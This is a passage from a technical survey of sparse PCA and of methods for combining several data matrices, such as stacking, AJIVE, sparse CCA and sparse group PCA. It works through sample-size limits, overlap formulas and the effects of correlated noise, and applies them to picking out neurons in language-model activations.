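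Johnstone and Lu's remedy is to discard most variables before running PCA. A variable with loading vⱼ has variance 1 + bvⱼ², while a variable outside the pattern has variance 1. So they keep the variables with the largest variances, run ordinary PCA on those, and set the smallest loadings to zero. This variance screening, also known as diagonal thresholding, restores consistency even when p is much larger than n. It works if the sorted loadings fall off quickly enough, even if none are exactly zero, but it needs a reasonable number of rows. With 1,000 rows, 1,000 variables and 50 to select, Johnstone and Lu put the chance of wrongly keeping or dropping any variable whose standard deviation is about 25% away from the cut-off below 5%.

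In one of their simulations, 1,024 rows of 2,048 variables contain a curve with three peaks. They first write each row as a sum of wavelets, which are short wave-like curves, because a few wavelets are enough to describe the peaks. In one run, screening kept 372 of the 2,048 wavelet coordinates. Over 50 runs, the average squared error of the estimated curve was about one-thirteenth of the error with ordinary PCA.

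Researchers still use the method. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Wavelets for Distributed Data* (Herrero, Fonseca and Pinheiro, 2026) applies it to data spread over several machines. Each machine estimates its own components and sends them to a central server. In a simulation with five machines and 500 rows on each, the error was larger with screening than without it for 50 variables (0.290 against 0.079), but smaller for 800 variables (0.213 against 0.317). With few variables there is little noise to remove, so the loss of signal from screening presumably outweighs the benefit.

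Sparsity helps most when rows are very scarce. Shen, Shen and Marron (2011), in *Consistency of sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size contexts*, keep the number of rows fixed while the number of variables grows. Ordinary PCA then finds the true direction only if the leading eigenvalue grows faster than the number of variables. Sparse PCA can find it if the eigenvalue grows faster than the number of nonzero loadings. If the eigenvalue grows more slowly than that, even an idealised sparse PCA returns a direction nearly perpendicular to the true one. As a rough illustration, with 10,000 variables and 100 nonzero loadings, ordinary PCA would need an eigenvalue well above 10,000 and sparse PCA one well above 100.

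Variance screening relies on every neuron having the same noise variance. A neuron with unusually noisy activations passes the screen whether or not it follows the pattern. Standardising the columns doesn't fix this, because it makes all the variances equal and leaves no differences to screen on.

### How close the estimated direction gets

A common measure of accuracy is the squared overlap, the square of the cosine similarity between the estimated and true loading vectors. Baharav, Nicol and colleagues (2025), in *Stacked SVD or SVD Stacked?*, use a formula for it as the starting point for combining several matrices. They write a single data matrix as X = θuvᵀ + E, where u and v have length 1 and the entries of E are independent noise with variance 1/p. Let c be the number of rows divided by the number of columns. As both numbers grow with c fixed, the squared overlap approaches

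(θ⁴ − c)/(θ⁴ + θ²) if θ⁴ > c, and 0 otherwise.

A square matrix has c = 1. If θ² = 2, the squared overlap is (4 − 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the estimate is 45 degrees away from the true direction. If θ² falls to 1, the squared overlap is zero, so the leading component no longer points towards the pattern, even though the pattern is still in the data.

θ measures the total strength of the signal, since θ² is the sum of the squared entries of θuvᵀ over all the rows. Extra rows therefore help only if they contain the signal. Suppose we double the number of rows in the example. If the new rows contain the signal as strongly as the old ones, θ² rises to 4, c rises to 2, and the squared overlap improves to (16 − 2)/(16 + 4) = 0.7. If the new rows contain only noise, θ² stays at 2 and the squared overlap drops to (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33. With four times the original rows and no more signal, the squared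 overlap is zero. For a signal that marks a rare phrase, a large random sample of text could be worse than a small sample in which the phrase is common.

In the spiked model every row carries the pattern with the same average strength, which makes θ² equal to bc. The squared overlap is then

(1 − p/(nb²))/(1 + p/(nb)) if b² > p/n, and 0 otherwise.

*Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (Wang, Berthet and Samworth, 2016) quotes this version, without the square, from Paul's 2007 work. For a layer of 3,072 neurons and a million independent tokens, the threshold is b = 0.055. A pattern with b = 0.1 would have a squared overlap of 0.67, and one with b = 1 would have 0.994. Both patterns are faint, since even the one with b = 1 accounts for only 0.03% of the layer's total variance.

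### The right direction but the wrong units

Amini and Wainwright point out that an estimate can be close to the true vector and still have a very different support, so a good estimate of the direction doesn't guarantee a correct list of units. The two-unit vector in the four-unit example is almost parallel to v but misses half of v's support. An estimate can also include too many units. With b = 1 and a million tokens, the ordinary PCA vector is almost perfectly aligned with the true vector, but all 3,072 of its loadings are nonzero.

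One can then pick out the right neurons if their true loadings are large enough. The typical error in each loading is about 0.0014 in this case, according to an approximation that Johnstone and Lu use to set their threshold. The largest of 3,072 such errors would be about 0.006. If 20 neurons share the pattern equally, each has a loading of 0.22, so the 20 largest estimated loadings almost certainly belong to the right neurons. But a neuron with a true loading of 0.002 would look like the thousands outside the pattern.

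Proofs of exact support recovery therefore need some minimum loading size. In one theorem by Wang and colleagues, the minimum is proportional to √(k log p/n) divided by the signal strength. Amini and Wainwright set every nonzero loading to 1/√k or −1/√k, so none is especially small.

Sparse methods deliberately set small loadings to zero. Ma describes this as trading variance for bias, because zeroing a small loading makes the estimate slightly wrong but also removes noise, which is hopefully the larger error. This works well for estimating a direction, but a researcher who wants to find every neuron that takes part in a signal will probably get an incomplete list, and the same method may return a longer list when it has more tokens.

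### What is possible and what is fast

Amini and Wainwright prove that no method can reliably recover the exact support from fewer than a constant times k log p rows, even if it checks every possible support. This is because there are up to about pᵏ possible supports, and the information needed to identify one grows with the logarithm of that number, which is k log p.

Variance screening needs on the order of k² log p rows. When k neurons share the pattern equally, each has a variance of 1 + b/k, compared with 1 for the other neurons. A variance estimated from n rows has an error of order 1/√n, and the largest error among p neurons is of order √(log p/n). The difference of b/k has to exceed the largest error, so n has to exceed roughly k² log p/b².

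For a layer with p = 3,072 neurons and a set of k = 20, k log p is about 160 and k² log p is about 3,200. These figures leave out constants and the strength of the signal. Weakening the pattern from b = 1 to b = 0.1 multiplies both requirements by 100, to about 16,000 and 320,000 rows. The constants can also be large. One guarantee by Wang and colleagues, for a convex method, requires more than 256 k² log p rows, or over 820,000 in this example. Methods often work with far fewer rows than the proofs require.

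Amini and Wainwright showed that convex relaxation needs only about k log p rows whenever its solution corresponds to a single loading vector, so for some years it seemed that the method might close the gap between 160 and 3,200 rows. In *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?*, Krauthgamer, Nadler and Vilenchik (2015) then proved that for weak signals the solution stops corresponding to a single vector once k is larger than about √n. In their simulations, convex relaxation did about as well as plain variance screening. They also proposed a simpler method, covariance thresholding, which sets the small entries of the whole covariance matrix to zero and takes the leading eigenvector of the result. Their simulations suggest that it works with about k² rows, which drops the log p factor but still grows with the square of k.

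The planted clique problem in computer science also gives a reason to think that no fast algorithm can do much better. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. Someone then secretly chooses a group and makes all of its members friends with each other. By chance alone, the largest group of mutual friends would have fewer than 30 people, so checking every possible group would reveal a planted group of 40, but this would take far too long. The known fast algorithms need a planted group whose size is at least proportional to the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here.

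Wang and colleagues turn this puzzle into a sparse PCA problem. They draw two separate sets of people at random and build a table with one set as rows and the other as columns. An entry is 1 if the two people are friends and −1 if they aren't. For each row, they toss a coin to decide whether to flip all its signs. If a row belongs to a member of the planted group, its entries in the other members' columns all have the same sign. In every other row, the signs in those columns are random. The members' columns therefore share a sparse pattern, and a method that finds which columns carry it also finds members of the group. The remaining members are easy to identify because they are friends with nearly all of those already found.

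So a fast sparse PCA method that always worked with far fewer than k² log p rows would also solve planted clique problems that computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve, though nobody has proved this. The argument applies to methods that work across a wider class of data than the spiked model with normal noise. For that model, Krauthgamer and colleagues only conjecture that the same limit holds.

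The gap also closes when the signal is strong. Krauthgamer and colleagues prove that, with more variables than rows and b above √(p/n), the k largest loadings of ordinary PCA identify the support as long as n is much larger than k log p. In the example with b = 1, ordinary PCA starts to detect the pattern at p/b² = 3,072 rows, close to the 3,200 for variance screening. So for 20 neurons out of 3,072, fast sparse methods may offer little advantage over keeping the largest loadings of ordinary PCA, at least when the data contain only one pattern. The advantage should be greater for smaller sets, since k² log p is only about 200 when k = 5.

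### What more tokens cannot fix

Researchers can often record millions of tokens from a language model. A million is about 300 times the larger requirement in the example, so the number of rows is seldom the main obstacle to finding a small set of neurons. It could still be the main obstacle for an extremely faint pattern, since variance screening needs about 32 million rows when b = 0.01. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent, so a million tokens provide less information than a million independent rows.

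The other assumptions are a greater concern because more data can't make them true. Suppose 20 neurons share a pattern with b = 1, and one neuron outside the pattern has a noise variance of 3 instead of 1. The variance along the pattern's direction is 2, which is less than 3, so the leading component is the noisy neuron alone, for both ordinary and sparse PCA. Even unlimited tokens would not change this. Standardising the columns fixes this example because it reduces the noisy neuron's variance to 1 and leaves the variance along the pattern at about 1.9. Standardising would not help if the noise came from several neurons that varied together more strongly than the 20 in the pattern.

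## Combining several matrices to find a shared signal

A pattern too faint to find in one activation matrix may be detectable in several together. The two basic ways to combine matrices are to stack them into a single table and take its SVD, or to take an SVD of each matrix and then combine the leading vectors. Baharav and colleagues, whose single-matrix formula the last section used, work out how accurate each approach is.

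### Stacking first or decomposing first

Their model has M matrices with the same p columns but different rows:

Xᵢ = θᵢuᵢvᵀ + Eᵢ.

All the matrices share the loading vector v, but each has its own row pattern uᵢ and signal strength θᵢ. The noise is as before, and cᵢ is the ratio of rows to columns in Xᵢ.

The first method, Stack-SVD, stacks the matrices vertically and takes the leading right singular vector of the result. The second, SVD-Stack, computes the leading right singular vector of each matrix, makes these M vectors the rows of a small matrix, and takes the leading right singular vector of that. This is a kind of averaging that is unaffected by the arbitrary sign of each vector, which could make a plain average cancel out.

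If every matrix has the same θ and c, the squared overlap between the estimate and v approaches

- Stack-SVD: 1 − (c + θ²)/(Mθ⁴ + θ²) if Mθ⁴ > c, and 0 otherwise;
- SVD-Stack: 1 − (c + θ²)/(Mθ⁴ + θ² − (M − 1)c) if θ⁴ > c, and 0 otherwise.

With four square matrices (M = 4, c = 1) and θ = 0.9, θ⁴ is only 0.66, so each matrix alone is below the detection threshold and its leading vector has an overlap of 0 with v. Combining the four vectors still gives 0. The stacked table has four times as many rows and four times the squared signal, so its c is 4 and its θ² is 3.24. The single-matrix formula then gives (10.5 − 4)/(10.5 + 3.24), or about 0.47. Each matrix contains some evidence about v, but SVD-Stack loses it when it first reduces the matrix to one vector.

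The choice between Stack-SVD and SVD-Stack matters much less when the signal is stronger. If θ² = 2, each matrix alone gives a squared overlap of 0.5, and combining four gives 0.83 with Stack-SVD and 0.80 with SVD-Stack.

Stack-SVD can fail when the matrices differ in quality. For two square matrices with θ = 1.2, Stack-SVD gives 0.56 and SVD-Stack gives 0.47. If seven square matrices of pure noise are added, Stack-SVD drops to 0 because the extra rows add noise but no signal. SVD-Stack still gives 0.47 because the leading vectors of the noise matrices point in unrelated directions, and only those of the two original matrices align.

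### Weighting the matrices

One can avoid this by multiplying each matrix by a weight before stacking. Baharav and colleagues prove that the best weights for Stack-SVD are proportional to

wᵢ = θᵢ/√(θᵢ² + cᵢ).

A matrix with no signal gets a weight of zero, and among matrices of the same size, those with a stronger signal get more weight. The method detects the pattern when the sum of θᵢ⁴/cᵢ across matrices exceeds 1, so many weak matrices can add up to a detectable signal. For SVD-Stack, the best weight is 1/√(1 − βᵢ²), where βᵢ² is the squared overlap that matrix i achieves alone, and matrices below the threshold get a weight of zero.

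If all the matrices share the pattern fully, optimally weighted Stack-SVD is never worse than the other versions. In one example, two matrices have θ = 0.95 and c = 1, and a third contains only noise and has twice as many rows. Weighted Stack-SVD reaches a squared overlap of about 0.25, while unweighted Stack-SVD and both versions of SVD-Stack get 0.

The weights depend on the signal strengths, which a researcher doesn't know in advance. If at least one matrix is above the threshold, the researcher can use its leading vector to measure the signal strength in the others. To do this for another matrix X₂, the researcher multiplies it by this vector and takes the squared length of the result. Noise alone would give about c₂, so any excess comes from the signal. If no matrix is above the threshold, this doesn't work, and Baharav and colleagues recommend stacking the matrices without weights or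 leaving some out.

The methods were tested on gene-expression data from 3,798 cells of eight known types. Part of the data was divided into ten smaller matrices, and artificial contamination was added. When the contamination was mild, Stack-SVD did better than SVD-Stack, with or without weights. When one matrix was nearly clean and the others were almost all noise, both unweighted methods got worse as more matrices were added, while the weighted ones stayed about the same. The decline of unweighted SVD-Stack is a reason for caution about relying on the theory for a single pattern, which predicts that noise matrices won't affect it. These data contained about ten patterns, some presumably weak.

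### Which dimension is tokens and which is units

The formulas cover both kinds of sharing from the first section, but the rows and columns change places.

| | One layer, several texts | Several layers or models, one text |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vector | Loading vector over units | Token pattern |
| Rows in the formulas | Tokens | Units |
| Columns in the formulas | Units | Tokens |
| c for each matrix | Tokens ÷ units | Units ÷ tokens |
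| How to place the activation matrices | On top of each other | Side by side |
| Loading vectors | One for all the texts | One for each layer or model |

In the first case, each new text adds rows to the activation matrix. In the second, one transposes the activation matrices before applying the formulas, which is the same as placing the original matrices side by side. The toy table at the start has this arrangement, with layers A and B next to each other. Its leading left singular vector is the shared token pattern, and its leading right singular vector consists of the two layers' loading vectors, one after the other.

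For a layer of 3,072 neurons and a million tokens, c is about 326 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. This difference matters because Baharav and colleagues also prove that, when c is at most 1 for every matrix, discarding the matrices below the threshold and stacking the rest without weights is at least as good as SVD-Stack with the best possible weights. So when there are more tokens than units, stacking is probably the better choice for a token pattern that several layers fully share.

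Scale matters for whole matrices as it does for single columns, because a layer with large activations can dominate the stacked SVD. The formulas assume that all matrices have the same noise level, so Baharav and colleagues estimate each matrix's noise level from what remains after removing its main patterns, then divide the matrix by it. The formulas also assume that the noise in different matrices is independent, which is doubtful for layers of one network that process the same tokens, as the next section explains.

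### When the matrices share the signal only partly

Two layers may have similar but not identical token patterns. Baharav and colleagues study two matrices of equal strength whose patterns have cosine similarity s, and ask how well each method recovers the two-dimensional space spanned by the patterns. The maximum score is 2. For square matrices with θ² = 2, their formulas give the following scores.

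| Similarity s | SVD-Stack | Stack-SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

When s = 0, the matrices have nothing in common, and stacking them only adds noise to each pattern. SVD-Stack avoids this by first finding each pattern in its own matrix. In this example, it does better than stacking the matrices until the patterns are almost identical. Its best weights also don't depend on how similar the patterns are, which is convenient because similarity is hard to estimate.

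The score increases when a method finds any pattern, including one that occurs in only one matrix. To find what two layers share, a researcher needs a method that separates the shared patterns from those that occur in only one layer.

### Separating shared patterns from private ones

The standard model for this problem is JIVE (joint and individual variation explained). It applies to K matrices with the same rows, such as the activations of K layers on the same tokens. Each matrix is modelled as the sum of patterns shared by all the matrices, patterns private to that matrix, and noise. *Estimating shared subspace with AJIVE* (Yang and Ma, 2025) analyses AJIVE, a fast method for fitting the model. The user must specify r, the number of shared patterns, and rₖ, the number of private patterns in matrix k. AJIVE then works as follows.

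1. Take the SVD of each matrix and keep its leading r + rₖ token patterns.
2. For each matrix, form the projection onto the space that these patterns span, and add up the K projections.
3. Take the leading r eigenvectors of the sum as the shared patterns.

Without noise, a token pattern that lies in all K spaces has an eigenvalue of K, while a pattern that lies in one space and is perpendicular to the others has an eigenvalue of 1. A pattern's size doesn't affect its eigenvalue once the first step has included it. Multiplying each activation matrix by the shared patterns then gives a separate loading vector for each layer.

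Yang and Ma also show that stacking can give the wrong answer even without noise. In terms of activations, their example has two layers of three neurons and three tokens. The shared signal occurs only at token 1, and only neuron 1 carries it. Each layer also has a private signal at tokens 2 and 3, which all three neurons carry. The private signal has opposite signs at the two tokens in the first layer and the same sign in the second. If the private signals change each neuron's activation by 0.5, the two layers' activations are:

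| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The shared token pattern is (1, 0, 0), but the stacked SVD returns about (0.79, 0.62, 0) because neuron 1 carries both kinds of signal, which makes them vary together in the stacked table. AJIVE returns exactly (1, 0, 0) because it is the only direction in both layers' spaces. If polysemantic neurons are as common as they appear to be, the stacked SVD could make this kind of error frequently in real layers.

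A pattern is private only if the other matrices lack it. Yang and Ma use a number, δ, to measure how different the private patterns are. It is zero when all K matrices have a private direction in common, and it reaches 1 − 1/K when the private patterns are all perpendicular. When δ is zero, the common private direction can't be distinguished from a shared one. A pattern that three out of four layers share falls between private and shared, and newer variants of JIVE explicitly allow for such cases.

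### The limit on adding more matrices

With noise, AJIVE doesn't keep improving as the number of matrices grows. Let ρ be the ratio of noise to signal in each matrix. For a few patterns of similar strength in matrices of similar size, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound of Yang and Ma on the error is roughly

ρ/√K + ρ²/δ.

The first term shrinks as K grows, because errors in different matrices partly cancel out. The second doesn't depend on K. If ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the terms are 0.05 and 0.02 with four matrices, and both are 0.02 with 25. Beyond that, adding matrices brings little benefit. The error also levels off in simulations. Yang and Ma prove that some error remains however many matrices are used, even for a spectral method given extra information about the true patterns, so the limit isn't just a weakness of their proof. Recording forty noisy layers instead of twenty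 may therefore help less than reducing the noise in each.

For two matrices, Song, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Subspace Intersection*, trace part of the error to a bias and remove it. The singular vectors of a noisy matrix lie partly outside the true signal space, and this leakage is greater for vectors with smaller singular values. AJIVE on two matrices amounts to finding a vector in one estimated space that cancels a vector in the other. Without noise, each shared pattern produces an exact cancellation, which corresponds to a zero eigenvalue of a small matrix of inner products. Leakage adds to the diagonal of this matrix. Equal leakage would raise all the eigenvalues by the same amount and leave the eigenvectors unchanged, but unequal leakage rotates the eigenvectors, which biases the estimate.

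The correction first rescales each singular vector so that all vectors from the same matrix leak equally, then subtracts this common leakage from the diagonal. Finally, it reconstructs the shared patterns from the eigenvectors with eigenvalues nearest zero. The rescaling comes from the same random-matrix theory as the overlap formulas. When the numbers of shared and private patterns are similar, the error bound's term that is quadratic in the noise shrinks by a factor of √(n/r), where n is the number of rows and r is the number of shared patterns. With 10,000 tokens and one shared pattern, that is a factor of 100, although the bounds omit constants and the other error terms remain.

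Song and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor. Part of the remaining error depends on the weaker of the two matrices. With a very clean recording of one model, we can locate its signals precisely, but we still need the other recording to determine which are shared.

### Choosing units across two matrices

AJIVE and its correction find token patterns but don't limit the number of units. If several texts share a loading vector, one can stack their activation matrices and run any of the earlier sparse methods on the result, which selects one set of units for all the texts. Baharav and colleagues leave the theory of sparse multi-matrix methods to future work, so their overlap formulas don't describe the accuracy of this approach.

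For two layers or models that process the same tokens, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a natural choice. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that are as strongly correlated as possible. Variance within one matrix doesn't count, so a faint signal that both layers carry can outrank a large signal that only one carries. Sparse CCA also limits the number of units in each sum. Asteris, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple and Provable Algorithm for Sparse Diagonal CCA*, study the version

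maximise aᵀXᵀYb subject to ‖a‖₂ = ‖b‖₂ = 1, ‖a‖₀ ≤ k₁ and ‖b‖₀ ≤ k₂.

This is a sparse SVD of XᵀY, a table with one row per unit in X and one column per unit in Y. In the toy example with layers A and B, it has four nonzero entries:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 60 | −20 |

The table's leading singular vectors, (0.45, 0, 0.89) and (0, 0.95, −0.32), are the loading vectors of the two layers. Its size doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

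Finding the best pair of supports is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Asteris and colleagues narrow the search to the leading r singular vector pairs of XᵀY. Their algorithm draws a random combination of these and keeps the k₁ largest entries to get a. It then multiplies a by the rank-r approximation of XᵀY and keeps the k₂ largest entries of the result to get b. It repeats these steps and returns the best pair it found. The user can set the exact number of units through k₁ and k₂. With enough draws, the algorithm has a guarantee on the quality of its result, but the number of draws required grows exponentially with r.

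This version of sparse CCA assumes that the units within each matrix are uncorrelated. Suppose the columns are standardised and the limits are ten units in layer A and one in layer B. One neuron in A has a correlation of 0.9 with a neuron in B, while ten identical neurons in A each have a correlation of 0.4 with another neuron in B. The single neuron scores 0.9 and the ten duplicates score 0.4 × √10 ≈ 1.26, so the method selects the duplicates, even though their weighted sum still has a correlation of only 0.4 with the neuron in B.

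Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, criticise this assumption because it can produce misleading associations when variables depend strongly on each other. Their method, ECCAR, keeps the correlations within each matrix. It estimates a table B that links every unit in X to every unit in Y, by solving

minimise ½‖XBYᵀ/n − I‖² + λ‖B‖₁.

Here n is the number of tokens, and ‖B‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of B's entries. The problem is convex, and the SVD of the solution gives the weights for both matrices. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method rarely selects irrelevant units and finds the exact supports if the true signals are strong enough. The method took a few minutes on one gene-expression dataset where other methods with guarantees hadn't finished after 12 hours. The proofs require independent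 rows and exclude variables that are nearly copies of each other, so they may not apply to layers with many redundant neurons.

### Choosing units across many matrices

Standard CCA handles two matrices. *A flexible framework for sparse simultaneous component based data integration* (Van Deun, Wilderjans and colleagues, 2011) covers the case of more than two, starting from a model in which all the matrices share the same scores. In a network, this means each component has one pattern across tokens and a separate loading vector for each layer. One way to fit this model is to place the matrices side by side and run sparse PCA. The ordinary L1 penalty (the lasso) then keeps the strongest loadings regardless of layer, so it may keep none in some layers.

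Other penalties depend on how the loadings are divided among layers. The group lasso adds up the lengths of the layers' loading vectors, while the elitist lasso adds up the squares of their L1 norms. Suppose the layers are equally large and only two loadings are nonzero, both equal to 1. The group lasso penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41 if both are in the same layer and 2 if they are in different layers. The elitist lasso penalty is 4 for the same layer and 2 for different layers. The group lasso therefore tends to drop whole layers but keeps every unit in the rest, while the elitist lasso selects a few units within each layer. The sparse group lasso combines the lasso and the group lasso, so it can drop whole layers and also select units within the others.

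Van Deun and colleagues tested the penalties on 28 samples of *E. coli*, with 144 substances measured by one instrument and 44 by another. With a similar share of zero weights, the lasso fitted the data better than the elitist lasso, presumably because it didn't have to select substances from both instruments. In a network, the elitist lasso selects neurons from every layer even if some layers don't carry the signal, so its selection is not evidence that the signal is present in every layer.

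### Sparse group PCA

Sometimes the columns of different matrices correspond to each other as well. Xu, Lei and Roeder (2026), in *Sparse Group Principal Component Analysis via Double Thresholding*, look for multicellular programmes, which are sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together in several cell types. Each row of their data is a person, and each column is one gene in one cell type. The columns for the same gene form a group. A programme should involve few genes, and a gene may belong to the programme in some cell types but not others.

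The residual stream of a single model has a similar structure. Rows are tokens, and a group consists of the same coordinate in every layer. Neurons in separately trained models do not form such groups unless one first matches them across models.

The algorithm adds one step to the usual loop of multiplying, soft-thresholding and normalising. After the multiplication, it computes the length of each group's part of the result. If the length is below a group threshold, it sets the whole group to zero. Otherwise, it shortens the group's part by the threshold, keeping its direction. It then soft-thresholds the remaining entries one by one.

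For example, suppose after the multiplication, one coordinate has the values (3, 2.5, 0.2) in three layers and another has (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Their lengths are 3.91 and 1.04. A group threshold of 1.2 removes the second coordinate and shrinks the first to (2.08, 1.73, 0.14). An entry threshold of 0.5 then gives (1.58, 1.23, 0), so the first coordinate remains in two of the three layers. The entry threshold alone would have kept the second coordinate in all three. The algorithm finds further components by deflation, which carries the risks described earlier.

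Xu and colleagues choose the two thresholds by resampling. They draw many random halves of the rows, fit a loading vector to each half, and compute the absolute inner product for every pair of vectors. They average these products into an alignment score and pick the thresholds that maximize it. They then refit the component to all the rows, with both thresholds multiplied by √½ because estimates from twice as much data are less noisy. Plotting the score against the number of selected variables also helps decide how many components to keep. For a truly sparse component, the score should peak near the correct number of variables, while for noise it keeps rising as more variables enter.

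The rule favors stable results, even when they don't reflect a shared signal. For example, if one very noisy neuron dominates every half-sample, the alignment score is close to 1. With text, one would also have to keep tokens from the same passage in the same half, or the halves would agree partly because they share passages.

In simulations with 100 rows and 300 groups of 3, 5 or 10 variables, only three groups were active, usually with 80% of their variables. Sparse group PCA estimated the loading vectors more accurately than ordinary PCA and the penalized matrix decomposition of Witten and colleagues. The other two methods had false-positive rates close to one, so they kept nearly all the irrelevant variables. Sparse group PCA had the lowest false-positive rate in every setting and missed about as many true variables as the others. It also did best with three components at once and when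 every variable in the active groups took part. The data had exactly the group structure that sparse group PCA assumes. Part of the gap probably comes from tuning, because the penalized matrix decomposition usually sets its penalty to predict deleted entries rather than to select the right variables.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to four types of immune cell from 158 people with lupus and 98 without. The data covered 3,667 genes, but most were recorded in only one cell type and just 95 in all four. The method found four programmes, in which 15, 32, 18 and 45 genes, respectively, took part in all four cell types. The fourth programme therefore used nearly half of the 95 genes recorded in every cell type. Activity in the first and fourth programmes differed between patients and controls, according to a test that corrects for using the same data to find and test a programme. The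 first programme mainly involved CD8⁺ T cells, which earlier work had found to function abnormally in lupus.

The accuracy guarantee requires the size of each group to be small compared with the logarithm of the number of groups. Data with four cell types and 3,667 genes come fairly close, since each group has size 4 and the logarithm is 8.2. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 residual-stream coordinates doesn't meet the requirement, because each group has size 32 and the logarithm is only 8.3. One could still run the algorithm on all 32 layers without the guarantee, or use only a few layers.

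### The same units or different ones

The methods that select units differ in whether they return one set for all the matrices or a set for each.

| Method | What the matrices have in common | Units selected |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse PCA on matrices stacked on top of each other | Units | The same set in every matrix |
| Sparse CCA | Tokens | A different set in each of two matrices |
| Simultaneous components with the lasso or sparse group lasso | Tokens | A different set in each matrix, possibly none in some |
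| Simultaneous components with the group lasso | Tokens | All units in some matrices and none in others |
| Simultaneous components with the elitist lasso | Tokens | A different set in each matrix, with none left out |
| Sparse group PCA | Tokens and units | One shortlist of units, from which each matrix can drop some |

For separately trained networks, only the methods that need nothing in common except tokens apply directly, and these don't pair up individual neurons.

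## What goes wrong when units and tokens are not independent

The guarantees so far mostly assume that noise is independent across units, tokens and, when there are several, matrices. A neural network probably violates all three. Dependence makes a recording less informative than one of the same size with independent noise, and can lead a sparse method to choose the wrong units.

### Many units that count as a few

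When several units follow the same signal, averaging them should cancel much of their noise. If the noise has variance 1 in each of m units and is independent, the noise in the average has variance 1/m. If every pair of units has a noise correlation of ρ, the variance is (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m instead. The average is then only as precise as an average of

m_eff = m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent units, which is the effective number of units. For 3,072 neurons and ρ = 0.1, it is about 10. More neurons would hardly help, because m_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. Even with ρ = 0.01, the 3,072 neurons are worth only about 97.

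This matters most when we look for a token pattern that several layers or models share, because each unit is then another measurement of the pattern. The overlap formulas from the last section would count the layer as 3,072 separate measurements.

Correlated noise also produces a large component of its own. With ρ = 0.1, the direction in which all 3,072 neurons rise and fall together has a variance of 308. A component made of 20 standardised neurons can't have a variance above 20, so ordinary PCA would find the noise component first.

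In real data, some pairs of units are much more strongly correlated than others. In *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks*, Morales, di Santo and Muñoz (2023) analysed recordings from 16 regions of the mouse brain at rest. They repeatedly merged the most strongly correlated neurons into larger groups and measured the variance of each group's summed activity. With K neurons in a group, this variance would grow like K if the neurons were independent and like K² if they were perfectly correlated. It grew like K^1.38, on average across regions. The effective number of independent neurons therefore grows like K^0.62, so a group of 128 is equivalent to about 20 independent neurons. For a random group of 128, the effective number would probably be higher, because the merging put the most similar neurons together.

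### Correlated noise can win the selection

Suppose a layer contains four groups of units, with no correlation between groups:

- 50 units whose noise has variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.2;
- five units that share a strong signal, with b = 5 in the notation of the spiked model, plus independent noise of variance 1;
- five near-duplicates, which are units with almost the same activations, here with variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.9;
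- five units that share a weaker signal, with b = 2.5, plus independent noise of variance 1.

The table gives the variance of the best component within each group.

| Group | No limit | At most five units | At most five units, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 correlated units | 10.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Strong five-unit signal | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Five near-duplicates | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Weak five-unit signal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

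Without a limit on the number of units, the method finds the 50 correlated units first, because their many weak correlations add up to 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. With a limit of five, it can use only five of them, which gives 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so it finds the strong signal first. Sparse PCA has this advantage over ordinary PCA only when the limit is close to the number of units in the signal. With a limit of 27, the correlated group reaches 6.2, and the method finds it first again.

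Even with the limit, the near-duplicates rank above the weak signal, with a variance of 4.6 against 3.5. Standardising makes this worse, because the near-duplicates then rank above the strong signal too. Each unit in the strong signal has a variance of 2, half of it from noise, so the correlation between two of them is only 0.5. Standardising removes their extra variance but doesn't change this correlation.

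Computing several components helps. In the standardised example, the near-duplicates would come first, the strong signal second and the weak signal third. But in a layer with a hundred such groups of near-duplicates, the signals would appear only after the first hundred components.

A more thorough remedy is to whiten the data, transforming it so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. This requires an estimate of the noise covariance, N, separate from the total covariance, S, because whitening with S would give every direction the same variance and leave nothing for PCA to find. A researcher who has text that lacks the signal can estimate N from it, then maximise vᵀSv/vᵀNv with a limit on the number of nonzero entries in v. The correlated units and the near-duplicates then score 1, because their variance is the same in both texts, while the strong signal scores 6. Using the ratio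 also keeps the limit on the original units, whereas whitened coordinates mix them.

Using the ratio requires knowing in advance which text lacks the signal. The ratio is also unreliable in directions where the noise hardly varies. For example, the difference between two of the near-duplicates, scaled to unit length, has a variance of only 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in the estimate of S doubles that direction's score.

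Such remedies are still needed even with a stronger theorem. *Nonconvex Statistical Optimization* (Wang, Lu and Liu, 2014) gives guarantees for sparse PCA without assuming the spiked model. Its method solves a convex relaxation approximately, then refines the result with a power-method loop that keeps only the strongest variables. It finds the leading sparse directions of the total covariance, regardless of what produced them. If near-duplicates have the largest variance, they are the correct solution, even if the researcher wanted something else.

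### Choosing among near-duplicates

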